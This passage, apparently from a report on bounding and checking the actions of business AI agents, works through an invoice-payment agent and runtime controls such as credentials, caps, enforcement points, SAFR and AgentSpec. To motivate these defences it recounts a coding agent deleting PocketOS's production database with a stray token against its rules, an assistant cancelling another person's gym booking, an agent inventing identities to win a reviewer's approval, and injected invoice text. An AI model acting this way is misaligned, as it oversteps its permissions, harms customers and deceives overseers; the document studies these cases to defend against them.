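Conditions also need data sources. Romanova recommends that policies written for machines specifically list their data sources and include a schedule for updating them, which policies for people usually leave out. The table gives both for the invoice agent. The invoice register is the software that turns each incoming invoice into fixed fields, and the company chose the time limits itself.

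| Attribute | Permitted values | System that supplies the value | Oldest acceptable value | If the value is missing or too old |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency | Euro | Invoice register | No limit, since an issued invoice does not change | Clerk |
| Invoice amount | Above €0 and up to €5,000, including VAT | Invoice register | No limit | Clerk |
| Supplier | Exactly one matching record, with the status "approved" | Purchasing's live supplier list | 15 minutes | Retry for an hour, then clerk |
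| Bank details | Last changed, or first entered, at least 30 days ago | Change log of the supplier database | 15 minutes | Retry for an hour, then clerk |
| Purchase order | Same supplier as the invoice; invoice amount within 2% of the order's unpaid amount, both including VAT | Purchasing's order system | 1 minute | Clerk if the invoice names no order; otherwise retry for an hour, then clerk |
| Daily total | Agent's payments so far today plus this invoice, up to €50,000 | Payment service | Read at the moment of payment | Hold every invoice and tell the clerk |

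All six rows must hold when the agent pays. An invoice that fails any of them goes to the clerk.

Several entries are more precise than the one-sentence version of the domain. If a supplier's bank details have never changed, the 30 days count from when they were first entered, which excludes a supplier that joined last week. Comparing the invoice with the unpaid amount, rather than the original order, catches duplicates. The paper merchant's order was for €1,820, so any invoice from €1,783.60 to €1,856.40 matches, including the one for €1,840. Once the agent has paid that invoice, nothing remains unpaid on the order, so a second copy fails.

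The purchase order must also belong to the supplier that sent the invoice. Otherwise, an approved supplier could quote another firm's order number and pass every row. Checking the supplier and the order separately would miss how they relate, just as separate limits for speed and rain would.

A value's age is measured from when the source system last confirmed it, not from when the agent fetched it. A value fetched seconds ago from a copy that updates overnight can therefore be hours out of date. The table requires the agent to use the live list, and a supplier can receive payments for at most 15 minutes after being removed.

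Strict limits on the age of data create extra work for the clerk. At 200 invoices a day, a half-day failure of the supplier list could leave the clerk with about 100 extra invoices, nearly all of them valid. If the daily total is missing, the agent stops all payments instead of passing the invoices to the clerk one at a time, because the missing total affects every invoice and gives no information about any particular one.

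Ambiguous values need the same care as missing ones. *Beyond Document Retrieval* (2026) describes agents that answer questions from company databases. In its controlled study, most of the improvement came from checking whether the available data could support an answer. This check made the agent abstain when a name was ambiguous or a measure unsupported, instead of answering confidently and wrongly. The supplier row requires exactly one matching record because two companies may trade under similar names. The paper also warns against silently dropping the forbidden part of a request and answering the rest. By the same logic, the agent should send the whole of a €5,600 invoice to the clerk rather than pay €5,000 towards it.

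An ODD normally permits whatever it does not mention, so the company should also record what it has deliberately left unrestricted. The invoice agent accepts any language, layout and invoice date. It also ignores the account number printed on the invoice and pays into the account in the supplier's record, so a missing digit or a fraudster's account number on the invoice does no harm.

### Whether open language defeats the method

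The table is easy to write because invoices come with amounts and order numbers. But many agents receive requests in ordinary language and read some material written by people outside the company, and some agents also choose their tools during a session. Nobody can list everything that such an agent may encounter, so writing a domain for it seems impossible.

Hsu and colleagues concede much of this for platforms where large firms let staff build their own agents. They cite one at the payments company Stripe that connects a single agent service to more than a thousand skills and tools. They call the domain of such a platform "open by construction" and conclude that a single Profile covering all of it would be too broad to mean anything.

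But an ODD only needs a test for whether a situation falls inside it. No car maker lists every possible motorway scene, and the invoice table covers countless documents that nobody has written yet. The difficulty is that some conditions, such as whether a supplier's explanation is true, can't be measured the way a gauge measures rainfall.

The operational design domain of a business agent should bound the data sources the agent reads, the tools it can call and the effects it can have, while leaving the meaning of the language it handles partly unbounded. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) supports this approach by distinguishing what an agent is able to do from what it has authority to do. A model acting as a research analyst may be able to write a valid order to a stockbroker, but the order goes no further if a system outside the model withholds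 the authority to place it.

Suppose the invoice agent reads an email, apparently from the paper merchant, with new account details and the explanation that the merchant's bank is closing. Even if the model treats the email as genuine, it has no permission to edit the supplier's record, so payments still go to the old account. If the company enforces the table outside the model, no wording of the email can direct money to an account that is not on record.

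Open-ended requests need a further step. In *FAVA* (2026), a language model translates a task from ordinary language into a structured request for permissions, and a formal checker compares the request with the company's policy. The checker either grants a set of permissions or produces a counterexample showing how the task would break the policy. New facts that emerge during the work trigger another check before the agent changes anything. The guarantee depends on several assumptions, including that the policy is correct and that the software carrying out the actions follows the checker's decision.

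Hsu and colleagues propose a platform-wide ceiling for tools chosen during a session. An agent may choose only from a closed register of tools, cannot exceed a stated level of autonomy and cannot reach data outside its authorised context. The platform also records what each session was able to do. The claim that these limits hold covers every agent on the platform, so a single counterexample disproves it.

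A company can also reduce the amount of free-form text it has to handle. Romanova notes that trains and aircraft are safer than cars despite being faster, and credits their dedicated infrastructure. The equivalent for invoices would be a portal where suppliers fill in fixed fields instead of emailing documents. Small suppliers may dislike it, and the description field would still contain free-form text.

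These bounds don't prevent some harms. An approved supplier can bill for paper it never delivered, because the table doesn't require proof of delivery. A supplier that discovers the 2% tolerance can add almost 2% to every bill. If every supplier did this, the company would overpay by up to about €980 a day, even though every invoice would be within the domain. The company could prevent the first harm by requiring a delivery record. It could limit the second by reducing the tolerance, but this would give the clerk more work.

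The reply helps much less with agents whose whole output is language. The alert-triage agent could recommend dismissing a genuine laundering case while using only permitted sources and tools, leaving the analyst's review as the only protection. Hsu and colleagues include a pass-or-fail condition in the agent's Profile that its drafts contain no invented facts, but a test can only sample drafts and cannot prevent the next bad one. FAVA has a related weakness in its translation step. If the model mistranslates the request, the checker may work correctly and still approve the wrong task.

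A closed register of tools also reveals little about what an agent can do when one of the tools is very general. A web browser or a command line is a single entry but can produce an almost unlimited range of effects, so the company has to restrict what the tool can reach as well as decide whether the agent may use it. Some firms cannot complete the register because their older systems make it hard to identify every tool an agent can use. Hsu and colleagues recommend close scrutiny of any such deployment and have asked for comments on whether their scheme should accommodate these firms or simply record the gap.

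## Building limits into credentials, tools and infrastructure

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses to manage bookings, payments and vehicle records. The agent had access to a command line, which can be used to do almost anything, and it found a credential that nobody had meant it to use. The founder of PocketOS and the company that hosted the database both published accounts, which agree on most of the steps.

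### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS kept its data at the hosting company Railway, on a virtual disk called a volume. Its founder, Jer Crane, describes the events in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The agent was the programming tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was working in staging, a copy of the system where developers test changes, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, which nobody had asked it to do.

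The agent needed an API token to delete the volume. An API token is a string of characters that a program uses in place of a password when it sends commands to a service. The agent found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created this token to add and remove web domains, but it gave access to the whole Railway account, including production, the live system that customers use. The agent sent a single request to delete the volume, which held the production database. Railway's API did not require confirmation. Crane says this took nine seconds.

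The volume's backups disappeared with it, and the latest copy PocketOS could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental businesses that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the businesses reconstruct the bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

Written instructions did not prevent this. According to Crane, both Cursor's built-in rules and PocketOS's own project rules forbade destructive commands. When Crane asked for an explanation, the model listed the rules it had broken, which Crane calls a confession. The model wrote this list after the deletion, so it is weak evidence of the cause, but it does suggest that the rules were in the model's context.

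Railway recovered the data over the weekend. Crane announced the recovery on Sunday (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*). Railway also added soft delete to its API, which keeps deleted volumes recoverable for 48 hours. Its web dashboard already had this protection (Railway, 2026, *Changelog #0288*).

Crane writes that Railway offered no way to restrict a token by operation, environment or resource. But an August 2025 version of Railway's *Public API Reference* already describes project tokens that work in only one environment, such as staging. Crane seems to be right about operations, since the token types in Railway's *Public API* differ only in which resources they reach. Mahmoud Abdelwahab, who works for Railway, concedes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that it was not obvious which token to choose and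 that the easiest route gave more access than the work required.

Crane and Abdelwahab also describe what happened to the backups differently. Crane writes that the deletion destroyed them, and Railway's *Backups* documentation warns that "wiping a volume deletes all backups". Abdelwahab writes that the deletion made the backups look unavailable in the dashboard, and that Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site. Neither account makes clear which copy Railway restored.

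Railway's chief executive told ABC News that the restoration took 30 minutes, but he counted from when he and Crane made contact. Crane had posted a public message to him within ten minutes of the deletion and was still waiting for an answer about recovery more than 30 hours later.

Several limits could have interrupted the sequence:

| Step | Limit that would have stopped it | Available to PocketOS at the time? |
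|---|---|---|
| The agent finds a token in an unrelated file | A workspace that contains only the files for the task | Yes |
| The token works in production | A token tied to staging | Yes |
| The token permits deletion | A token that can only manage domains | No |
| The agent calls Railway's API directly | A network rule that blocks the API | Yes, if the task did not need Railway |
| The deletion takes effect at once | Soft delete | Only in the dashboard |
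| The backups disappear too | A copy held elsewhere under a different credential | Yes |

The token's original job, managing domains, complicates the second row. If the domains led to the live service, as they probably did, a staging token could not have managed them. A project token for production could have, but it could probably also have deleted the volume. Only a restriction by operation would have allowed the token to manage domains but not delete the volume.

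### Twelve classes of action

The MLCommons draft by Hsu and colleagues sorts agents' actions into twelve classes, which provide a vocabulary for restricting operations. The classes are ordered by how hard an action is to undo and how serious its consequences are. The last column of the table applies them to the invoice agent.

| Class | Example | Reversible? | Invoice agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 Read | Query transactions | Not applicable | Permitted: invoices, orders, supplier records |
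| A2 Analyse | Reconcile figures | Not applicable | Permitted: compare invoice and order |
| A3 Draft for a person | Write a memo | Fully | Permitted: explanation for the clerk |
| A4 Recommend or route | Escalate a case | Fully | Permitted: send an invoice to the clerk |
| A5 Write internally | Update a customer record | Yes | Permitted: closing note. Prohibited: supplier records |
| A6 Submit or commit internally | Close a case, merge code | Partly | Prohibited, including changes to purchase orders |
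| A7 Communicate externally | Notify a customer | Hardly | Prohibited |
| A8 Transact within bounds | Block a card | Partly | Prohibited |
| A9 Move funds | Release a payment | No | Permitted: invoices inside the ODD |
| A10 File with a regulator | Submit a return | No, and it has legal effect | Prohibited |
| A11 Change access or infrastructure | Alter permissions, deploy to production | No, and it adds further risk | Prohibited |
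| A12 Delegate | Create another agent | Extends what the agent can do | Prohibited |

The order only roughly follows reversibility. A message to a customer (A7) is harder to take back than a block on a card (A8), but the block directly affects the customer's money. Reading has no reversibility grade because the draft leaves data theft out of its scope. An agent that can read every employee's salary may still be a serious risk, so the draft records data sensitivity separately.

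A list of permitted classes of action leaves gaps because one class can contain both harmless and dangerous actions. In the draft's example, a coding agent may read but may not access secrets, such as passwords and tokens. Without this exception, permission to read would also have allowed the PocketOS agent to read the stray token.

The invoice agent has the same problem with class A5, which covers both the closing note it has to write and edits to a supplier's bank details. Such an edit is easy to reverse, but any payment sent to the new account in the meantime is not. The company therefore has to prohibit changes to supplier records explicitly.

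Permissions also accumulate. Under the rules in Railway's *Access Groups*, a person who receives access to a project from several sources gets the highest role among them. With such a rule, one permission list can grant an action that another omits, so blocking the action requires a prohibition that overrides every grant.

### Actions divided among several agents

Hsu and colleagues point out that several agents can together carry out an action that none of them has permission to carry out alone. For example, one agent retrieves data, another uses it to construct a transaction and a third submits the transaction.

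Suppose the purchasing department has its own agent, which may update supplier records but cannot pay anyone. A fraudster posing as the paper merchant sends it a new account number, and the purchasing agent updates the record. For the next 30 days, the merchant's invoices go to the clerk because the bank details are too recent. After that, if the clerk has not noticed the fraud, the invoice agent starts paying the fraudster. Both agents have kept to their permissions, and every invoice that the invoice agent paid met the conditions of the ODD.

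*Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes software for running agents under explicit permissions. It lists a related threat called the confused deputy, in which a model uses a legitimate capability for the wrong person or purpose. The purchasing agent is an example because it uses a legitimate capability for the fraudster.

Hsu and colleagues recommend testing the agents together and recording in the system's Profile both the combined action and the points in the chain where a control applies. Here, the best place for a control is the change of bank details. Purchasing could stop its agent from making these changes and have an employee phone the supplier, on a number already on file, to confirm any change.

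### The layers around an agent

Hsu and colleagues call everything that contains an agent its control envelope, the C in their scope S(D). Their catalogue lists 55 controls in six layers:

- Model (9 controls): instructions and habits such as writing out a plan, flagging irreversible actions and refusing work outside the agent's scope.
- Tool (10): narrow credentials, spending caps and the absence of dangerous operations.
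- Harness (11): logs, session budgets, a kill switch and human approval.
- Environment (9): isolation from production, network rules, and rollback of committed changes.
- Inter-agent (8): rules on which agents may delegate to which, and separate credentials for each.
- Control plane (8): registration, versioning and staged release of agents and tools on a shared platform.

The last two apply only to multi-agent systems and to platforms. Most model-layer controls influence what the model proposes but do not determine it, so they do not count as limits. The tool and environment layers contain most of the restrictions that hold regardless of what the model proposes.

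No layer is sufficient alone, and a control may be documented but not enforced. For example, a policy may specify read-only access while the credential in use also allows writing. The draft requires the Profile to show such a conflict, which a company can find with little effort by comparing the policy with the credential's settings.

### A separate identity for each agent

An agent using an employee's login can access whatever the employee can, unless somebody restricts it. Railway applies its group permissions to everything a person signs in to, including its API and agent tools. An administrator who connects an agent may therefore give it far more access than its task requires.

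If the invoice agent has its own identity, the company can give it fewer rights than any clerk and revoke them without locking anyone else out. The payment service can also record which payments the agent made and count the agent's daily total separately from any clerk's.

Giving an agent a separate identity does not by itself restrict what it can do. An agent with its own login and an administrator's permissions can do as much damage as one using the administrator's login. It can also use somebody else's token, as the PocketOS agent did. Railway's API handled that agent's request like one from any automated script because the token was valid.

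### Narrow and short-lived credentials

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out the principle of least privilege, under which every program and user should have only the access that the job requires. For the invoice agent, this means a credential that allows it to read four systems, write a note and release payments of up to €5,000. The database rejects any request from the model to change a supplier's record.

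*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) tested eleven models on tasks where a tool with fewer privileges was enough, and most of them sometimes chose a more powerful one. Three models, including Claude 4.6 Sonnet and GPT-5.2, did so in fewer than 10% of cases. The models did this more often after failures, when many agents moved quickly to more powerful tools. The PocketOS agent also turned to a more powerful credential after a setback, although one case is not enough to establish that the cause was the same. Newer models may behave better, but a credential that lacks a privilege blocks its use whichever tool the model chooses.

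Even with least privilege, the agent can misuse the access its job requires. The invoice agent must be able to move money, so limiting its credentials cannot stop it from paying a forged invoice that meets every condition.

Short-lived credentials limit the damage from a lost or forgotten token. The example token in Railway's *Login and Tokens* documentation expires after one hour. If PocketOS had used such a token for its domains, the copy in the file would almost certainly have expired before the agent found it.

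But an agent with a working token can delete a database in seconds, well within the hour. Programs that run for longer may also receive a refresh token, which Railway's *Scopes and User Consent* describes as a way to get new access tokens without another sign-in. Storing a refresh token in a file would recreate the original problem. It is safer for the harness to hold the credential and attach it to each call after the model proposes the call, so the credential never appears in the model's text or in a file the agent can read.

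### Tools without the dangerous operation

The company can also leave an operation out of the agent's tools. The invoice agent has no tool for editing suppliers, so the model cannot propose a valid call to edit one. The payment tool could accept only an invoice number. The payment service would then look up the amount and the account, so the model could not misstate either.

Withholding a tool from an agent offers little protection if the agent can perform the same operation another way. Abdelwahab claims that Railway's MCP server, a standard connection between agents and the company's services, makes it impossible for an agent to "go rogue" because it offers only predefined tools. At most, this is true of agents that have no other access to those services. The PocketOS agent used its command line to call the API directly, bypassing the tools and dashboard that Railway had designed to be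 safe.

The predefined tools may themselves include destructive ones. Railway's own agent can propose deletions, but according to Abdelwahab it holds them for the user to review, a form of human approval. In *The railway agent WIPED my production database volume!*, danniel-porto (2026) feared that one such session had deleted a production volume, but a reply on Railway's forum explained that the user had discarded the changes and the system had never applied them. In *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, another customer, johanstivenrengifo, reported that the agent had deleted a database volume. The customer later marked the report as solved without a public explanation, so it doesn't show whether the review step always works.

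### Caps on value and rate

A cap limits the total harm from actions that the other limits fail to block. The invoice agent's daily cap means the company can lose at most €50,000 a day, even if every invoice the agent pays is forged.

That may still be too much to lose in the few seconds it takes to make ten payments of €5,000. An additional cap of €10,000 an hour would give someone time to notice, but it would also block valid payments on busy days, when many invoices arrive together.

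Caps on the number of requests stop runaway loops but not a single destructive request. Railway allows customers on its Pro plan 10,000 API requests an hour, but the PocketOS agent deleted the volume with one. A company should therefore set caps in units that measure the harm, such as euros paid or records deleted.

### When two payments pass the same cap

A cap can also fail when two payments reach it at the same time. Suppose the company runs two copies of the invoice agent to clear a backlog. The copies have already paid €47,000 today, and each now proposes a payment of €2,500. Both checks read the total of €47,000 before either payment changes it. Each check calculates €47,000 + €2,500 = €49,500, which is under the cap, and lets its payment through. The day's total is now €52,000, which is over the cap.

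The domain table in the previous section requires the agent to read the total at the moment of payment, but even an up-to-date reading does not prevent this error, which arises between reading the total and adding to it. The error grows with the number of copies. If ten copies each read a total of €45,000 and then pay €5,000, the day's payments reach €95,000.

The remedy is to check the total and reserve the amount in one indivisible step. The payment service keeps two figures, the amount paid and the amount reserved for payments in progress. It accepts a payment only if

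paid + reserved + new amount ≤ €50,000

and adds the new amount to the reserved figure before handling any other request. Programmers usually do this with a lock or a database transaction, which makes the second request wait until the first has updated the figures.

| Event | Calculation | Result | Paid | Reserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the example | | | €47,000 | €0 |
| First payment requests €2,500 | 47,000 + 0 + 2,500 = 49,500 | Accepted | €47,000 | €2,500 |
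| Second payment requests €2,500 | 47,000 + 2,500 + 2,500 = 52,000 | Refused | €47,000 | €2,500 |
| First payment completes | | | €49,500 | €0 |

*Agent libOS* (2026), a design for software that runs agents, makes the same distinction between a preliminary check, which sets nothing aside, and a reservation. If the operation definitely never started, the software releases the reservation. If the connection fails and nobody knows the outcome, the software counts the maximum as used unless it has a better measurement. For the invoice agent, a payment with an unknown outcome should therefore keep counting against the cap until someone checks with the bank.

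The agent might also repeat a payment after losing the connection. Railway's API documentation warns developers not to assume that a repeated command will run exactly once. The payment service can prevent a double payment by storing each invoice number with its reservation and returning the existing result when the same number arrives again.

When the final cost of an action is unknown, reserving budget for it can block other actions that the budget could have covered. *Token Budgets* (2026) tested three agents that ran at the same time and paid for language model calls. Each had to reserve 31 units before a call, but in a run with a budget of 100, the three together spent only 69. With a shared budget of 60, two agents could not hold reservations at once, although two average calls would have cost only 46. Dividing the 60 equally would have been worse, because no agent could start a call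 with only 20 units. An invoice has an exact amount, so the payment service never needs to reserve more than it will spend. It may still refuse a second payment because it has reserved money for a first one that later fails.

### Separating test from production

A test environment lets developers and agents make mistakes on data that nobody depends on. Its credentials also have to be separate from those used in production. PocketOS's agent was working in staging, but the token in the file also worked in production. If the test system contains only test credentials, a mistaken command fails when it reaches the live system.

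The company should give the invoice agent's test version a separate payment service that moves no money. Invented supplier records are better than copies of real ones, which would still expose bank details if the test system leaked them.

None of this protects the live system from an agent that runs in it. The approved invoice agent has to use real credentials and real money, so the other limits must restrict it.

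### Network restrictions

An agent's machine can normally reach the whole internet, but a company can restrict it to a list of addresses. The invoice agent needs to reach only the invoice register, the supplier and order systems, the payment service and the model's provider. If hidden text on an invoice leads the model to propose sending supplier data to a website that isn't on the list, the network blocks the connection.

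A list of allowed addresses cannot distinguish between harmless and harmful requests to the same address. Railway's API uses one address for everything, so a rule that let the PocketOS agent read the status of a staging service would also have let it delete a production volume. Blocking only the deletion would have required a rule engine, a program between the agent and the API that reads each request and checks it against written rules.

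Data can also leave through the permitted addresses. The invoice agent sends text to the model's provider on every round of its loop, and network controls cannot detect whether that text includes more supplier data than the task needs.

### Reversible deletion

Soft delete makes deletions reversible for a limited time, even when the agent has a valid credential and every earlier limit has failed. Abdelwahab describes the aim as making destructive actions slow and recovery fast.

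Soft deletion doesn't keep the service running. A deleted volume keeps its data but is effectively frozen during the 48 hours, according to a Railway reply in *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected*. PocketOS's customers would still have had no bookings until somebody restored the volume.

A 48-hour recovery period can also be too short. PocketOS noticed its loss at once, but if an agent deletes an archive on Friday afternoon and nobody looks for it until Monday morning, the period will have ended. A reply to pig113-collab in *Database lost* confirms that Railway cannot recover the data after that, or after a forced deletion.

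A longer recovery period helps only if the agent cannot end it early. Roboflow's *Soft delete for projects, versions, and Workflows* describes a 30-day trash folder that users can also empty immediately. Deleting items and emptying the trash should therefore require different credentials. Backups should likewise be out of reach of any credential the agent might hold or find.

Payments have no equivalent of a trash folder, but the company can delay them. If the payment service collected the day's payments and sent them to the bank at four o'clock, a clerk could cancel a wrong one until then. The action would belong to class A8 until four o'clock and to A9 afterwards. The delay matters little for an invoice due next week, but it wouldn't work for an agent that has to block a stolen card within milliseconds.

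### Ceilings for a whole platform

Setting all these limits separately for every agent becomes impractical in a large firm. Hsu and colleagues cite the bank BNY, which reports that 20,000 employees are building agents on its Eliza platform. They propose that such a platform have its own Profile stating its ceilings. The platform has to make forbidden classes of action unavailable in software, because a written policy would depend on thousands of people configuring their agents correctly.

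An agent built on the platform inherits the platform's controls, and its Profile refers to the platform's Profile. An independent assessor can then verify the ceilings once for all the agents. Each agent's Profile may remain a simple summary of its settings unless the agent is risky enough to need its own tests.

A platform ceiling should only reduce what an agent can do. If the platform allows payments of up to €10,000 and the invoice agent's own limit is €5,000, the lower figure applies. If an engineer mistakenly enters the platform ceiling as €100,000, the invoice agent still cannot pay more than €5,000, but any agent whose owner relied on the ceiling alone can pay ten times as much as the company intended. If the engineer instead enters €1,000, every agent on the platform refuses valid invoices above that amount.

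Hsu and colleagues acknowledge this concentration of risk. An over-broad credential template or a compromised tool in the shared register would affect every agent built with it, but the fault would not appear in any agent's own Profile. A breach of the platform's ceiling immediately voids every Profile that depends on it. Testing a platform thoroughly enough is still an open problem when it has thousands of constantly changing agents.

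Railway's API shows the same effect on a smaller scale. One delete operation had no delay, which put the data of every customer who stored it there at risk until a single correction protected them all. A company can reduce the risk by applying a new ceiling to a few agents first and recording which agents depend on each shared component. It should also enforce the most important limits outside the platform. The invoice agent's €5,000 limit, for example, is in the payment service, so a mistake in the platform's settings cannot raise it.

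## Checking each action before it runs

The limits in credentials and services hold whatever the model proposes, but each covers only part of the domain. The payment service can reject a €7,400 payment, but it has no record of when a supplier's bank details last changed. The six conditions of the invoice agent's domain depend on several systems, so a program called the enforcement point has to combine information from them before each payment. After the model proposes a tool call, the enforcement point decides what happens to it before it runs.

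### What an enforcement point needs

An enforcement point works only if every call passes through it, the agent cannot alter it, and it bases its decisions on data it has verified itself.

Saltzer and Schroeder, who described least privilege in 1975, called the first of these requirements complete mediation. SC Media's commentary *The API was built for applications* describes a case without it. A man in Melbourne asked his AI assistant to move him up the waiting list for a gym class. The agent discovered that the gym's booking API did not check who was cancelling a reservation, so it cancelled the place of the person ahead of him. He moved from fourth to third, and the agent could not undo the cancellation. A check in the gym's app would not have helped, because the agent called the API directly. For the invoice agent, the company can give the payment credential only to the enforcement point,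 so that a payment request arriving by any other route lacks a valid credential.

The company runs the check as a separate program and stores its rules where the agent cannot write, to keep the agent from altering the check. *Authority-Inference Separation in Agentic Finance* (2026) adds a way to detect outdated rules. The company records a hash of the approved rules, which is a short code calculated from their text, and the checking program rejects any rules with a different hash. This confirms which rules are in force, but people still have to judge whether they are good.

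The action must also stay the same after the check. According to PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can't Break*, finance chiefs are tying each approval to an exact amount, recipient and account, so that an agent cannot get one payment approved and send another.

The check needs verified data because the model's request may be wrong. The model may write that the supplier is approved after misreading a record or reading that claim in an invoice. An agent may also mislead on its own initiative. SC Media reports that Britain's AI Security Institute found 19 unauthorised actions in 122 evaluation runs. In the most serious case, an agent wrote malicious code and invented online identities to persuade a human reviewer to approve the code.

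For the paper merchant's invoice, the enforcement point therefore takes only the invoice number from the model. It reads the amount from the invoice register, the supplier's status from purchasing's list, the date of the last bank change from the change log, and the unpaid amount from the order system. It then calculates that €1,840 is about 1.1% above €1,820.

Any of these values can change between the check and the payment. *Context Is Not Authority* (2026), a design for agents in financial markets, places a final authorisation after the software has reserved the funds and just before it executes the transaction. The invoice agent's enforcement point could likewise reread the supplier's status just before each payment, which would add one lookup.

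### Allow, modify, ask or refuse

The enforcement point can allow the paper merchant's payment unchanged. It can modify a call, for example by masking a bank account number that the model has copied into its closing note. It can also hold a call and ask a person, or refuse the call.

Modifying is the riskiest of these for payments, since reducing the amount would create a part-payment that nobody requested. The harness must also report the change to the model, which would otherwise plan its next step as if its original call had gone through.

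A question to a person needs a deadline and a default answer. If the clerk has gone home, the payment should wait or lapse. If silence counted as consent, the payment would go through without review, and the question would only have delayed it. The section on approval covers how well people judge such requests.

The company also has to decide what happens when the enforcement point fails. Refusing every action is right for invoices, since most can wait a day, but it may be wrong for an agent that blocks stolen cards, because thieves can keep spending while the agent's actions are refused.

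### Singapore's SAFR framework

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the central bank and financial regulator, published a framework for such checks with industry partners on 3 July 2026, called Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR). *SAFR Assumes You Have Treblle* (Boksic, 2026) describes a 22-page white paper that eight industry firms helped to write, including Visa, Mastercard, HSBC and J.P. Morgan Chase.

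The white paper starts from three gaps that Boksic lists. Banks check models before deployment and audit results afterwards, but nobody checks the models' actions as they happen. When a system escalates a decision, a person often receives only an email or a dashboard flag, with no deadline or audit record. And each institution has built its own safeguards, which do not work with those of other institutions.

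SAFR puts a checkpoint between every decision by an agent and its execution. The agent's proposal travels in a "governance envelope", which Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* describes as a single structured record of what the agent intends to do, why, and on what evidence. Four components handle it:

- Agent identity: matches the proposal to a registered agent before any other check.
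- Controls repository: holds the institution's rules, drawn from its policies, regulation, product terms and the user's own instructions.
- Disposition engine: compares the action with the relevant rules and chooses an outcome.
- Audit log: records each decision in a form that people can add to but cannot change unnoticed.

The disposition engine can deny the action, escalate it to a person, execute it automatically, or let it proceed while flagging it for monitoring, which SAFR calls "observe". Boksic lists five factors that set how strict the engine should be: whether the action is reversible, how much money it involves, how badly it could affect a customer, how sensitive it is for regulators, and how unusual it is. For example, an invoice from an approved supplier could meet all the conditions of the invoice agent's domain but be unusual because its layout is completely new. The company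 could pay it under "observe" and have a clerk look at it the same afternoon. That review would catch a pattern of errors, but it would come too late for the first wrong payment, since nobody can recall a payment.

Some of SAFR's controls are exact, such as authorisation checks and exposure limits. Others are often probabilistic, such as judging whether the evidence for an action is good enough. The log has to record the envelope, the mandate, the rules applied, the outcome and its basis, and the time each stage took. An auditor could then reconstruct the reasons for a payment without relying on the model's later explanation.

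Fintech News Singapore describes two ways to install the framework. In the native version, the agent produces the governance record before each action, while in the gateway version, a separate program intercepts the agent's outgoing API calls. The native version can include the agent's reasons, but it relies on the agent's own description. Boksic reports that the white paper warns that hostile text could lead an agent to declare a false but consistent history. He recommends comparing the declaration with an independent record of the traffic. His employer, Treblle, sells such records, but the need for verified data is reason enough for the comparison.

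Baker McKenzie (2026) stresses that SAFR is neither regulatory guidance nor a statement of what supervisors expect, and that it does not anticipate either. Fintech News Singapore lists use cases from Mastercard, Visa, Ant International, Circle, Manulife and the OCBC group, in areas such as payments and wealth management. These use cases suggest that the design fits real systems, but the list doesn't show how many wrong actions the checkpoints stop.

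A checkpoint also needs a defined boundary to enforce. Hsu and colleagues treat their Profile and a runtime control like SAFR as two parts of one mechanism. The Profile states the boundary in a form that outsiders can examine, and the runtime control applies it to each action.

### Writing a rule in AgentSpec

*AGENTSPEC* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a small language for writing the rules. Each rule has a trigger (the event that activates it), a check (a list of conditions) and an enforcement (the response). In the paper's example, the user must confirm a bank transfer before it goes through if the recipient is not a verified family member.

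A rule for the invoice agent's bank details could look like this:

```
rule @recent_bank_details
trigger
    ReleasePayment
check
    !bank_details_unchanged_for(30)
enforce
    invoke_action(send_to_clerk)
    stop
end
```

The trigger fires after the model proposes a payment and before the harness executes it. The check calls an ordinary function that the company writes. This function reads the supplier database's change log and returns "true" only if the log is current and shows no change in the past 30 days. The exclamation mark means "not", so if the function returns anything else, the rule sends the invoice to the clerk and ends the agent's work on it.

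The wording of the check determines whether a failed lookup stops the payment. If the log is still unavailable after the hour of retries that the domain allows, the function returns "false" and the clerk gets the invoice. If the company had instead asked whether the details changed in the past 30 days, a failed lookup that returned "false" would have let the payment through.

AgentSpec applies a rule only when all the conditions in its check are true. If the company put all six possible failures into one rule, the rule would stop only invoices with all six. The company needs a separate rule for each failure, such as a wrong currency, too large an amount or an unapproved supplier, or one function that tests the whole domain. An action that matches no rule goes ahead, so the company should also add a rule that stops any tool call outside the permitted list.

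The enforcements correspond roughly to SAFR's outcomes:

| Verdict | SAFR | AgentSpec |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | Auto-execute, or observe | No rule applies |
| Modify | No separate outcome | Run a prepared action |
| Ask a person | Escalate | User inspection |
| Refuse | Deny | Stop, or return the violation to the model so that it can plan again |

### What the AgentSpec experiments found

Wang, Poskitt and Sun tested hand-written rules on three kinds of agent.

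| Agent | Test cases | Without rules | With rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 750 risky instructions of 25 kinds | Tried to run code in 422 cases | Flagged 333 programs, of which reviewers released 58 as harmless |
| Robot | 250 risky scenarios in ten hazard categories, plus safe tasks | Carried out 0–79% of hazardous tasks, depending on category, and 58.6% of safe ones | Carried out no hazardous tasks and 54.3% of safe ones |
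| Driving | 8 scenarios, mostly traffic violations | Broke a traffic law, crashed or got stuck | Complied in all 8 |

The totals for the programming agent are sums over the paper's 25 categories. They give a detection rate of 79%, lower than the paper's claim of over 90%. The difference probably comes from two categories in which the agent's programs did not contain the flaw that the instruction asked for. Excluding those 58 programs, the rules flagged 333 of 364, or 91%. Most of the remaining misses were programs with side-channel vulnerabilities, which leak secrets indirectly, for example through how long the program takes to run. The rules flagged only 3 of 25 such programs.

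The researchers wrote these rules from descriptions of the same risks they then tested, so the results show that the language can express the rules but are weaker evidence about risks nobody described. The programming test also contained only risky instructions, so it cannot show how often the rules would interrupt ordinary work, although the 58 harmless programs suggest that interruptions could be a problem.

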